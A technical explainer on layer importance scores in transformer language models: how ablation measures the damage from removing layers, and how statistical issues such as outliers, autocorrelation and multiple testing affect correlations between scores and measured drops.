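# Layer Importance Scores in Language Models and the Performance Lost When Components Are Ablated

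## Layers, importance scores and ablation

A layer importance score is a number indicating how much one part of a language model matters to the model's performance. Researchers can check the score through ablation, in which they disable the part, run the model again and record how far performance falls. If the scores are accurate, disabling the parts with high scores should reduce performance the most. Researchers report agreement between scores and ablation results that ranges from fairly strong to almost none, depending on which score they compute, how they disable the part and how they measure performance.

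### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers, each of which alters them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

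Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between token positions, by means of several attention heads that run in parallel. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small feed-forward network that treats every position separately. If z is a token's vector as it enters a layer, the layer does this:

z' = z + attention(z)

z'' = z' + MLP(z')

The notation omits that attention at one position also draws on the vectors of earlier tokens, and that a normalisation step rescales the vector before each sublayer. Even with these details included, each sublayer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running vector the residual stream and described it as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the original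 token vector plus the outputs of all the sublayers so far. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that any component can therefore influence any later one, however many layers lie between them.

The additions also make it possible to remove a layer. If both added terms are left out, z'' equals z, so the next layer still receives a vector of the right length, in the same space, and the computation can finish. In a network without residual connections, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so removing a layer's output would leave the next one with no input.

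A transformer still runs after a layer is deleted, but its output may not be sensible, because the later layers were trained on a residual stream that included the missing layer's contribution. In practice, the model often still performs well. Veit and colleagues found in 2016 that residual networks for images keep working after layers are deleted, while networks without skip connections do not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial; deleting any other barely changed the model's predictions. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72 to 95 per cent of the original prediction accuracy without retraining. The first layer was again the exception,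 and Lad and colleagues suggest that it works more like an extension of the token embedding than like an ordinary layer. They hypothesise that the other layers are robust because training through residual connections produces something like an ensemble of many short paths, so that no single path is indispensable.

Disabling attention also changes the output of the MLP in the same layer, because the MLP then receives z instead of z'. Some models avoid this by running the two sublayers in parallel on the same input. Pythia does so, which gives z'' = z + attention(z) + MLP(z), and *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives equations of the same form for a 7-billion-parameter model. In a parallel model, ablating attention affects other sublayers only from the next layer on.

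Researchers still have good reason to treat attention and MLP sublayers separately, because a single score for the whole layer can hide large differences between them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) collects figures from earlier pruning work on Mistral, an open-weight model. Removing eight attention sublayers lowered its average accuracy over several tasks from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight MLPs lowered it to 0.534. The gap was smaller in a LLaMA model, where accuracy fell from 0.682 to 0.681 without the attention sublayers and to 0.619 without the MLPs.

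### The four stages

Many scores require recording activations, the vectors that the model computes, which can be recorded at several points in a layer. *DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) uses four stages and defines them exactly.

| Stage | What the researcher records | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Before attention | The residual stream as it enters the layer | z |
| After attention | The attention sublayer's output, before the addition | attention(z) |
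| After attention is added to the residual stream | The stream between the two sublayers | z' |
| After the MLP | The MLP's output, before the addition | MLP(z') |

The last stage, "after the MLP", means the MLP's contribution alone, not z'', the stream leaving the layer. That stream is the next layer's reading before attention.

Two of the stages show the accumulated total and the other two each show a single contribution to it, so the same score formula measures different things at different stages. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer deleted about a tenth of the words from scientific papers and measured how far the averaged vectors in Google's Gemma model moved. The stream moved by 1.38 before attention and by 1.44 after the addition, while the attention output moved by 0.64 and the MLP output by 0.40.

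### Families of importance score

Scores based on input-output similarity compare the vector entering a layer with the vector leaving it, on the assumption that a layer matters little if it barely changes its input. The most common is the cosine score, also called Block Influence. It measures how much the layer changes the vector's direction, averaged over the tokens of a calibration set, which is the sample of text or questions used to compute the score.

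A score can also describe the vectors at one point in the model, without comparing a layer's input and output: how many directions they spread over, how sharply they turn from token to token, or how stable they are when the text is corrupted. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, brought these measures together to explain why middle layers often supply better text embeddings than the last layer does. Using them to predict the damage from ablating a layer is a different application that came later.

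Weight-based scores measure the size of a component's learned parameters, and gradient-based scores estimate how the loss would respond to a small change in them. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, tests one weight-based score, magnitude, and several gradient-based scores, including Taylor, Fisher and Hessian. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that gradients are local, meaning that they describe the effect of very small changes. Ablation is a large change, and in a highly nonlinear model its effect can differ from what the gradient predicts.

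The remaining family of scores measures direct contribution to the logits. McGrath and colleagues pass a sublayer's output straight through the model's final conversion to logits and calculate how much it adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. This gives the sublayer's direct effect, with everything downstream held fixed, whereas an ablation measures the total effect because it lets everything downstream respond.

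Terminology varies in this literature. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, use "relevance score" for the accuracy lost when they remove a layer, and Li and Janson likewise define importance as the gap in performance after ablation. Under these definitions, importance is the drop itself, so asking whether it predicts the drop is circular. The question is open only if "importance score" means a number computed before the ablation and "measured drop" means the result of the experiment.

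### Ways of disabling a component

The coarsest ablation skips a whole layer, so that z'' = z. This is equivalent to setting the outputs of both sublayers to zero. Setting the residual stream itself to zero would also erase the output of every earlier layer. To test one sublayer, a researcher sets only that sublayer's output to zero and leaves the other running.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero has no special meaning for an activation, and they consider mean ablation slightly more principled. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset, which keeps the component's constant contribution and removes the part specific to the current input.

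Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output the same component produced on another prompt. The replacement is a value that really occurs in the model, but the result depends on which prompt it comes from. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect varied a good deal between prompts, so they used replacements from 15 other prompts. The other prompt can also be chosen deliberately. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using activations from "The Louvre is in". The two prompts have the same language, grammar and kind of answer, so a change in the output points to components that deal with the landmark. This method does not reveal components that handle what the prompts have in common, however much the model needs them.

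Replacing a component's output with zeros, its mean or its output on a randomly drawn prompt removes the information it carried about the current input. Li and Janson call such methods total ablations. They point out that performance can suffer both from losing this information and from misleading information that the replacement value may introduce, so the same component can show different drops under different replacements.

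Other interventions alter a layer without disabling it. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) distinguishes deleting a layer from overwriting its weights with another layer's, exchanging two layers' positions, and averaging their weights. Deletion tests what the layer adds, overwriting tests whether another layer can replace it, and exchange tests whether the order matters. A layer can have one of these properties without the others. Garcia used different measures of similarity between layers to choose one layer to delete from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Comparing internal representations led to the choice of layer 7, and deleting it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6 per cent. The exchange test led to layer 17, whose deletion raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent. Layers with similar internal representations are evidently not always the least harmful to delete. Dehghanighobadi and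 Fischer use a still milder intervention, discarding part of what one layer's attention has stored about earlier tokens while leaving the layer running.

### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. It is usually what people care about, but it is coarse because each answer counts only as right or wrong. An ablation that almost flips a hundred correct answers leaves accuracy unchanged, while one with a slightly larger effect can flip them all and lower accuracy sharply. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such threshold measures can hide a component that contributes substantially, or make one contributor among many look decisive.

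Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so even a small drop in that probability raises it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. The two always rank ablations in the same order on a given text, but the gaps between ablations differ in size. A rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.1 raises perplexity by about 0.8, while a rise from 3.0 to 3.1 raises it by about 2.1. Increases in perplexity are therefore awkward to compare across models or texts.

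The logit of the correct token most directly reflects the model's internal computation. The logits are very nearly a linear function of the residual stream, so each component contributes a roughly separate term to a sum. Probabilities don't change linearly with the logits. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, a raw logit can change without affecting the prediction, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath and colleagues therefore subtract the average logit, and they track the token the model ranks first, whether or not it is correct. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer, but they caution that general damage to the model can also shift this difference.

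Some researchers compare the ablated model's output with the intact model's, without considering the correct answer. Lad and colleagues and Garcia both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens has moved. Because the divergence is never negative, it counts an ablation that corrects the model's mistakes as damage, while accuracy and loss would show an improvement.

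For multiple-choice tests, raw accuracy has the further problem that guessing earns points. Hinostroza and colleagues correct for it by measuring the share of above-chance performance that an ablation destroys:

1 − (ablated accuracy − chance) / (full accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model scores 65 per cent on a test with four options per question, where chance is 25 per cent, and removing a layer lowers its score to 45 per cent. Its margin above chance falls from 40 points to 20, so the corrected drop is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. On a test with two options per question, the same 20-point fall, from 70 to 50 per cent, would give a corrected drop of 1, because chance is 50 per cent.

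Hinostroza and colleagues count any ablated accuracy below chance as chance, which caps the measure at 1. The measure has no lower limit, and it is negative for a layer whose removal helps. They advise against using it when the full model does no better than guessing, because the formula then has no usable denominator. A model only slightly above chance is nearly as much of a problem, because the denominator is so small that a few questions answered differently can change the result greatly.

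### Two reasons for comparing score and drop

One reason to use importance scores instead of ablation is computing time. Ablating every layer in turn means running the whole calibration set once per layer, while a single run gives the cosine score for all layers. Hinostroza and colleagues timed both methods as guides for removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B on one graphics card. Averaged over four calibration sets, computing the cosine score took 8.64 minutes and measuring the accuracy drops took 4.60 hours. They estimated that removing half of a 70-billion-parameter model by measured accuracy would take between one and nine days on two larger cards. However, their gradient-based Taylor score took 10.37 hours, more than twice as long as the ablations.

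An engineer who wants to save compute by using a score instead of ablation needs evidence that the score predicts ablation results. It has to rank layers in roughly the right order on models and tasks where nobody has done the ablations, and it has to be right about the lowest-ranked layers, since those are the ones that will be removed. The engineer doesn't need to know why it works. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) proposes such a proxy, based on how much a layer magnifies or shrinks the relative errors passing through it. In LLaMA-2-7B, its rank correlation with the increase in perplexity from removing single layers was 0.46. This is modest, but removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers tested raised perplexity by less than half a point, so avoiding the few disastrous layers is most of what a proxy needs to do. If the engineer plans to retrain the model after removing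 layers, even the measured drop in performance is only a proxy for performance after retraining. *Drop-Then-Recovery* therefore judges its scores by how well the robot models perform after 30,000 steps of further training.

The other reason is to explain what a component does. A researcher might claim that a component recalls facts about landmarks, and cite the agreement between its importance score and the measured drop in performance as evidence. Predicting drops across a few dozen layers is weak evidence for such a claim. A large drop shows that performance depended on the component for those inputs and with that replacement, but the component may do something more general. For example, removing the first layer ruins performance on almost everything, which doesn't show that the first layer stores facts about landmarks.

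A component can matter even if ablating it barely reduces performance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the right output, so ablating just one causes no drop. Components in real models sometimes have backups of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also inserting a component's activations from an intact run into a run on a corrupted prompt to see whether they restore the answer. Both components in the example circuit would pass this test. Ablation tests necessity and restoration tests sufficiency, and neither result implies the other. A claim about landmarks also needs prompts that differ only in the landmark, and a check that the same ablation does not affect unrelated tasks.

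## Correlation statistics when a model has only a few dozen layers

Researchers usually compare importance scores with ablation results using a correlation coefficient, which ranges from −1 to +1. Each layer contributes one pair of numbers, its score and the performance drop measured when it is ablated. A model with 32 layers therefore provides only 32 pairs, and these are rarely independent, so the coefficient is less precise than it looks.

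### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Pearson's r measures how closely the pairs follow a straight line. For each layer, multiply the distance of its score x from the average score by the distance of its drop y from the average drop. Then add up the products and rescale:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r is 1 if the layers' pairs of importance score and performance drop lie exactly on a rising line. The calculation multiplies each layer's deviation from the average score by its deviation from the average drop, so one or two layers that are extreme on both can largely determine r. An r of zero doesn't prove that score and drop are unrelated, because a U-shaped relationship can also give zero.

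Spearman's rho is Pearson's r calculated on ranks instead of values. If no two layers tie, the formula reduces to

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a layer's two ranks and n is the number of layers. Rho is 1 whenever the score puts the layers in the right order, even if the relationship is curved. It ignores distances: the most damaging layer has rank 1 whether its removal costs 50 points or 21.

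Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of layers ranked in the same order by importance score and by performance drop, minus the number ranked in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A tau of 0.6 means that 80 per cent of the pairs are in the same order by both measures. Tau is usually smaller than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not comparable.

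The Conference on Machine Translation at first judged automatic quality metrics by Spearman's rho, then switched to Pearson's r in 2014, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020). Many translation systems were almost equally good, and rho heavily penalised metrics that ranked them differently from human judges. Middle layers of a language model pose the same problem. If removing any one of a dozen layers lowers performance by about a point, their order is mostly noise, and no importance score could reproduce it. By contrast, *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, uses rho rather than R², a measure of straight-line fit, because a few outliers produced a high R² where rho was low. R² was also high for one method whose scores ran in the wrong direction.

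### An example with eight layers

Suppose a model has eight layers with these invented values, where rank 1 is the highest score or the largest drop.

| Layer | Score | Drop (points) | Rank by score | Rank by drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 7 | 0.03 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
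| 8 | 0.20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

Pearson's r is 0.96, Spearman's rho is 0.69 and Kendall's tau is 0.57. Layer 1 alone contributes three quarters of the numerator in Pearson's formula. Without the first and last layers, r falls to 0.07, rho to 0.26 and tau to 0.20. The score ranks those two layers perfectly, so the squared rank differences add up to 26 with or without them. Including them makes the list longer, so the same errors lower rho less.

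Both sets of figures are correct. The score identifies the two layers whose removal would be disastrous, but it gives almost no information about the other six, which are the ones an engineer would consider removing. A reader who saw only the 0.96 would expect the score to be informative about all eight.

Mathur and colleagues found that outliers had the same effect in real data. Over 22 English–German translation systems, one automatic metric had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human judgement. Without the two worst systems, the correlation was −0.01. Outliers can also make a metric look worse than it is. The same metric gave a very high score to one poor English–Russian system, and removing that system changed the correlation from −0.77 to 0.13.

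Hinostroza and colleagues leave out the first and last two layers of each model, arguing that these are clear outliers and trivially easy to identify as relevant. This is reasonable if the researcher fixes the rule before looking at the correlations. Mathur and colleagues offer a rule that depends on the data. They calculate each value's distance from the median, multiply the median of those distances by 1.483, and discard any value more than 2.5 times that far from the median. Applied to the drops in the table, the rule discards layers 1 and 8 and keeps the rest. A rule based on the mean and standard deviation, with the same 2.5 multiplier, would discard nothing, because the 50-point drop inflates the standard deviation used to test it.

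They apply the rule only to the human ratings, which correspond here to the performance drops. A point with an unusual combination of values, such as a tiny score and a large drop, may reflect an error in the metric, and removing it would hide that error. Even their rule can remove an outlier that was scored badly, which makes the metric look better than it is, so they advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

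### How precise a correlation across thirty layers is

The standard significance test converts a correlation r across n layers into

t = r √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

and looks up p, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if score and drop were unrelated. With 27 layers, Spearman's rho must reach about 0.38 for p to fall to 0.05. With 31 layers it must reach about 0.355. Results close to these values can land on either side for no interesting reason. Among Dehghanighobadi and Fischer's correlations for Gemma, one of 0.3792 has p = 0.0511 and another of 0.3831 has p = 0.0485.

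A confidence interval is more informative than the verdict. An approximation due to Bonett and Wright, set out in *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients*, converts the correlation to z = arctanh(r), goes 1.96 √[(1 + r²/2)/(n − 3)] to either side and converts the two ends back with tanh. With 31 layers the 95 per cent intervals are wide:

| Observed rho | 95 per cent interval |
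|---|---|
| 0.355 | −0.01 to 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.16 to 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 to 0.86 |

A correlation that just reaches significance could therefore reflect anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. Correlations from smaller samples are even less reliable. When Mathur and colleagues compared German–English translation systems four at a time, one metric's correlation with human judgement was −1 for the top four systems and 1 for those ranked second to fifth.

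Comparing two scores on the same model requires a test of the difference between their correlations. If one has a rho of 0.5 and the other 0.3, comparing their confidence intervals ignores that both correlations use the same performance drops and that the scores may be similar. The translation conference uses Williams's test, which accounts for the correlation between the two metrics.

### Neighbouring layers resemble each other

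The critical values above assume that each layer is an independent observation. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) cites earlier work that found an almost perfect linear match between the representations in adjacent layers. If importance score and performance drop both change gradually with depth, two neighbouring layers provide little more evidence than one, and the score and the drop can correlate strongly by chance even if they are unrelated.

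Brain researchers have the same problem with measurements taken moments apart. In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) correlated activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. The two recordings were unrelated, so about 6 of the 114 correlations should have been significant at p < 0.05, but 40 were. After a correction for autocorrelation, the similarity of each measurement to those before it, only 3 were.

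Their correction is elaborate, but they also give a much simpler one that Bartlett published in 1935. It replaces the number of observations N with an effective number:

N_eff = N (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

Here a is the correlation between each layer's score and the next layer's score, and b is the same correlation for the performance drops. For 31 layers, if a and b are both 0.5, the effective number of layers is about 19, and the correlation needed for significance rises from 0.355 to about 0.46. If both are 0.8, the effective number is about 7 and the correlation needed is about 0.75.

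Autocorrelation affects the ordinary test only through the product of a and b, the autocorrelations of the two series, so the test holds if at least one series has none. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) states the same condition. Importance scores that vary smoothly across layers are therefore less worrying when the performance drops from ablation are erratic than when they are smooth too.

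Gahtan and colleagues apply a similar formula to the residual stream itself and obtain an "effective depth" between 1.15 and 2.30 for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers. This figure is unsuitable as the sample size for a correlation because the stream accumulates, so even layers that made completely unrelated additions would give an effective depth below 2. Gahtan and colleagues also warn that such formulas, strictly interpreted, require a stationary sequence, one whose statistical behaviour is the same throughout, and that a trained model's layers do not meet this requirement. Estimating a and b from 31 layers adds another error, because autocorrelation estimates from short series tend to be too low, a bias that *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* mentions.

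A permutation test needs no formula for the effective number. In the plain version, the researcher shuffles the drops among the layers thousands of times and counts how often the shuffled data correlate as strongly as the real data. Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that plain shuffling fails here because it destroys the smoothness of the series, which makes the shuffled correlations too weak to be a fair comparison.

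The rearranged performance drops must stay about as smooth as the originals. A researcher can slide them along the layers, or cut them into blocks and reorder the blocks. Yuan and Shou tried these and several other existing methods on unrelated simulated series, and each gave too many false positives in at least one stationary system. Their own method trims both ends of one series and slides the other past it, and they prove that its error rate stays within the stated limit if one series is stationary. But to reach p = 0.05, it must cut at least 19 observations from each end, or 38 in total, which is more than a 32-layer model has. Sliding the drops in a circle avoids the trimming, but 31 layers then allow only 31 arrangements, and the first and last layers, the least typical in the model, end up next to each other.

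With several models of the same depth, a better test is possible. The researcher correlates each model's scores with its own drops and with the other models' drops, then checks whether the matched correlations are higher than the mismatched ones. Both curves keep their natural smoothness in this comparison. Yuan and Shou describe it for experiments with repeated independent trials, but related models are not really independent, so the result is still approximate.

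### Depth can drive both numbers

Another advantage of mismatched models is that the mismatched pairs reproduce any broad pattern over depth that all the models share. For example, removing an early layer may do more damage because more layers depend on its output. Early layers may also have high scores for an unrelated reason, such as the residual stream still being small, so that any addition changes its direction more. The score would then correlate with the performance drop even if it contained no information beyond the layer's number.

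Partial correlation removes the part of a relationship that a third variable accounts for. With x for score, y for drop and z for depth, it is

r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

Suppose layers' importance scores correlate at 0.5 with the performance drops from ablating them. If both also correlate with depth at −0.7, the partial correlation controlling for depth is only 0.02. If both correlate with depth at −0.4, it is 0.40.

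This formula removes only a straight-line effect of depth. In the eight-layer example, the damage is greatest at both ends, and a straight line would miss most of that pattern. A curve would fit better, but with only thirty layers, a flexible curve can also absorb genuine effects. Controlling for depth can also be a mistake. If early layers matter because of the property the score measures, controlling for depth removes the effect being studied. A simple safeguard is to report how well layer number alone predicts the drop. An engineer can still use a score that predicts the drop only because it tracks depth, but the layer number would work as well and requires no computation.

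For components smaller than a layer, researchers can hold depth constant by comparing only components in the same layer. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, do this for a score of how strongly one component influences later ones, and call it the stricter test. For influence on attention, the average within-layer rho was 0.72 in their smallest model, against 0.84 with all layers pooled. In their largest model the within-layer average was higher, 0.86 against 0.76, so pooling across depths can understate a correlation as well as exaggerate it. However, they selected only five components per layer, and with five items a single layer's correlation is significant only if the rankings match perfectly, so the evidence comes from the average over many layers.

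### Many tests at once

Twenty independent tests of useless scores have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one result with p below 0.05. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond when they did not correct for the number of regions tested. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. The network had learned nothing, yet several features of its layers correlated "significantly" with whether film reviews were positive or negative.

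A layer study can easily involve many correlation tests. Dehghanighobadi and Fischer compute six metrics at four stages for three models and four datasets, which makes 288 correlations, and they highlight those with p below 0.05. About 14 would pass by chance if no metric were related to the performance drop. The tests also overlap. Effective rank is the exponential of spectral entropy, so these two metrics put the layers in nearly the same order and usually pass or fail together.

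The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 288 tests the threshold becomes 0.00017, and with 27 layers rho would have to reach about 0.66. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/288, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. This limit is not guaranteed under every kind of dependence between tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version guarantees it under any dependence, but its threshold is about six times stricter for 288 tests. *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes* uses this version together with smoothness-preserving permutations.

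These corrections use the individual p-values, so they can't fix p-values that ignored autocorrelation. A permutation test on the largest correlation accounts for both autocorrelation and multiple comparisons. *Subcortical electrophysiological activity is detectable with high-density EEG source imaging* describes a version for brain signals, which repeatedly shifts two recordings relative to each other by a random interval, recomputes every correlation and keeps only the maximum. An observed correlation is significant if it exceeds nearly all of these maxima. Adding near-duplicate scores such as effective rank and entropy barely raises this threshold, because they also rise and fall together in the shifted data. With thirty layers, however, there are still few possible shifts.

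*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the same analysis on a network with random weights. For layer scores, a researcher could compute the scores in an untrained copy of the model and correlate them with the trained model's performance drops. A high correlation would suggest that the architecture or depth explains the original result.

### Pooling tasks

Hinostroza and colleagues measure drops on ten tasks and plot each combination of layer and task as a point, which gives 280 points for each 28-layer model. If those points were independent, a correlation of 0.12 would be significant, compared with 0.37 for 28 points. But a layer that matters on one task often matters on others, and its score may hardly change between tasks. Under the general variance formula in Afyouni and colleagues' paper, if each layer's score is identical on all ten tasks and its drops on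 different tasks correlate at 0.5, the 280 points are equivalent to about 51 independent ones. If the drops are also identical across tasks, the 280 points are equivalent to 28.

Pooling data across tasks can also make the correlation reflect differences between tasks. If importance scores and performance drops are both higher on mathematics than on trivia, the pooled points will correlate even if the score cannot rank layers within either task.

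Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compare four ways of grouping such data, using automatic metrics that grade machine-written text. Applied to layers, the options are to:

- pool all the layer–task points;
- correlate across layers within each task, then average the results;
- correlate across tasks within each layer, then average the results;
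- average each layer's values over the tasks, then correlate across layers.

Correlating across tasks within a layer instead tests whether the score identifies the tasks on which that layer matters. Gao and colleagues computed Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients for each grouping. No two combinations of grouping and coefficient ranked the metrics identically, and the grouping affected the rankings more than the coefficient did.

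They favour pooling with Pearson's r because it distinguished best between metrics and gave the most consistent rankings when they split the inputs into random halves. However, both halves contained the same text-generation systems. By analogy, this kind of consistency would show that a result about one model's layers holds on new tasks, but not that it holds for other layers or models.

Researchers who pool results across tasks can get a realistic estimate of the uncertainty by clustering the data by layer. They repeatedly draw whole layers at random with replacement, keep all ten tasks for each drawn layer together, and recompute the correlation for each sample. The spread of these correlations then reflects 28 layers instead of 280 points. Clustering doesn't account for similarity between neighbouring layers, which needs a separate correction.

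### Choosing layers to remove

An engineer who plans to delete layers cares mostly about the bottom of the ranking. A rank table shows how well a score performs there. Each row is a layer's true rank by measured drop, each column is its rank by score, and each cell counts how often that combination occurred. Hinostroza and colleagues use such a table and report that the cosine score gave the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases. A random ordering of 28 layers would be wrong in 96.4 per cent, so requiring exact matches is too strict, and distance from the diagonal is a more useful measure.

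Top-k overlap counts how many of the k layers with the lowest scores are also among the k with the smallest drops. In the eight-layer example, the four lowest scores belong to layers 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the four smallest drops to layers 2, 3, 5 and 7. The overlap is only two, even though the Pearson correlation is 0.96. Choosing four layers at random would give the same overlap on average, since the expected overlap in a model with n layers is k²/n.

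Overlap doesn't measure how much performance a wrong choice loses. The individual drops of the four layers chosen by score add up to 18 points, compared with 6 for the best four and an average of 46 for four layers chosen at random. The score is therefore useful for avoiding layers whose removal causes large drops, although it identifies the layers with the smallest drops no better than chance. These sums are only for comparing the choices, because removing four layers together may lower performance by a different amount.

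Another option is to compute the correlation over only the relevant part of the list. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), which presents an automatic method for grading AI-written reports, does this because many weak systems can inflate a rank correlation. It recomputes the correlation on 12 systems that are likely to be strong. In practice nobody knows beforehand which systems are best, so it chooses them by the competing teams' own priority labels. An engineer can likewise compare only the layers with the lowest importance scores, since the scores are available before any ablation. For layers 4 to 7 in the example, rho is 0.8, but with only four layers a random order would reach at least 0.8 one time in six.

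## Input-output similarity compared with accuracy after removing a layer

The cosine score is the most common low-compute substitute for ablation, and Hinostroza and colleagues have tested it most directly. They computed the score for the layers of three language models, removed each layer in turn and compared the score with the change in accuracy. The relationship was moderate in one model and weak in the other two. They also proved that no score, however low, guarantees that a layer is safe to remove. Comparisons that use perplexity instead of accuracy have found a stronger relationship, though not in every model.

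### How the score works

For a single token, let x be the vector entering a layer and y the vector leaving it. Their cosine similarity is

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity between a layer's input vector x and output vector y is 1 if the layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged, 0 if the input and output are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The layer's score is 1 − cos(x, y), averaged first over the tokens of each text and then over the texts in the calibration set, so short and long texts count equally. The score runs from 0 to 2, and low values are supposed to mark layers the model can do without.

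If a layer's output were identical to its input, deleting the layer would change nothing. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov et al., 2024) extends this reasoning to layers that change their input slightly. Deleting a layer removes its contribution to the residual stream and also alters the contributions of later layers, because their input changes. If the stream changes slowly from layer to layer, the missing contribution is small and the later layers receive nearly the same input as before. The paper therefore predicts that deeper layers will be easier to remove, and that removable layers will have similar inputs and outputs.

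The argument assumes that a small change in the input to later layers causes only a small change in their output. If one of them is very sensitive to its input, an earlier layer that changes the residual stream only slightly can still determine the model's answer.

The score also ignores changes in the vector's length. This is partly reasonable because the normalisation step before each sublayer rescales the vector anyway, but length still affects how much later additions count. A layer that doubled the vector's length without changing its direction would score zero, although removing it would double the weight of the next layer's addition relative to the rest of the stream.

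The score also depends on depth because the stream grows longer as layers add to it. An addition of a given size then turns the stream less, so a late layer can get a lower score than an early layer that adds just as much. Gahtan and colleagues found that the average size of a layer's addition relative to the stream was 0.54 in a 12-layer Pythia model and 0.18 in a 64-layer Qwen model. If these additions were at right angles to the incoming stream, the cosine scores would be about 0.16 and 0.02.

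In 2024, Men and colleagues used the score, which they called Block Influence, in ShortGPT, a pruning method that deletes the lowest-scoring layers. Gromov and colleagues applied the same idea to groups of consecutive layers, comparing the vector that enters a group with the one that leaves it. In a 2024 study, He and colleagues mapped the score across datasets and concluded that mostly the same layers are unimportant whatever the task. All three groups assumed that the score reflects the damage from removing a layer.

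### Correlations in three models

Hinostroza and colleagues chose 32-layer versions of Mistral, Pythia and OLMo. They excluded the first two and last two layers, leaving 28 per model. They used ten datasets: web text (C4), three collections of instructions and answers (CodeAlpaca, LIMA and MathInstruct), and six multiple-choice tests (BoolQ, ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA and Winogrande).

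The correlation between the score and the change in performance after removing a layer was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Hinostroza and colleagues plotted a loss of performance as a negative change, so the negative correlations mean that removing layers with higher scores tended to do more damage. If these are Pearson correlations, as the paper's "R" suggests, the score accounts for 21, 5 and 2 per cent of the variance in the change in performance.

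The estimates are imprecise. If the 280 points for each model carry as much information as about 51 independent ones, as in the earlier example of pooled tasks, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be significant, and only Pythia's does. The 95 per cent interval would be 0.21 to 0.65 for Pythia and −0.13 to 0.41 for OLMo. The intervals overlap considerably, so it isn't certain that the score works better in Pythia.

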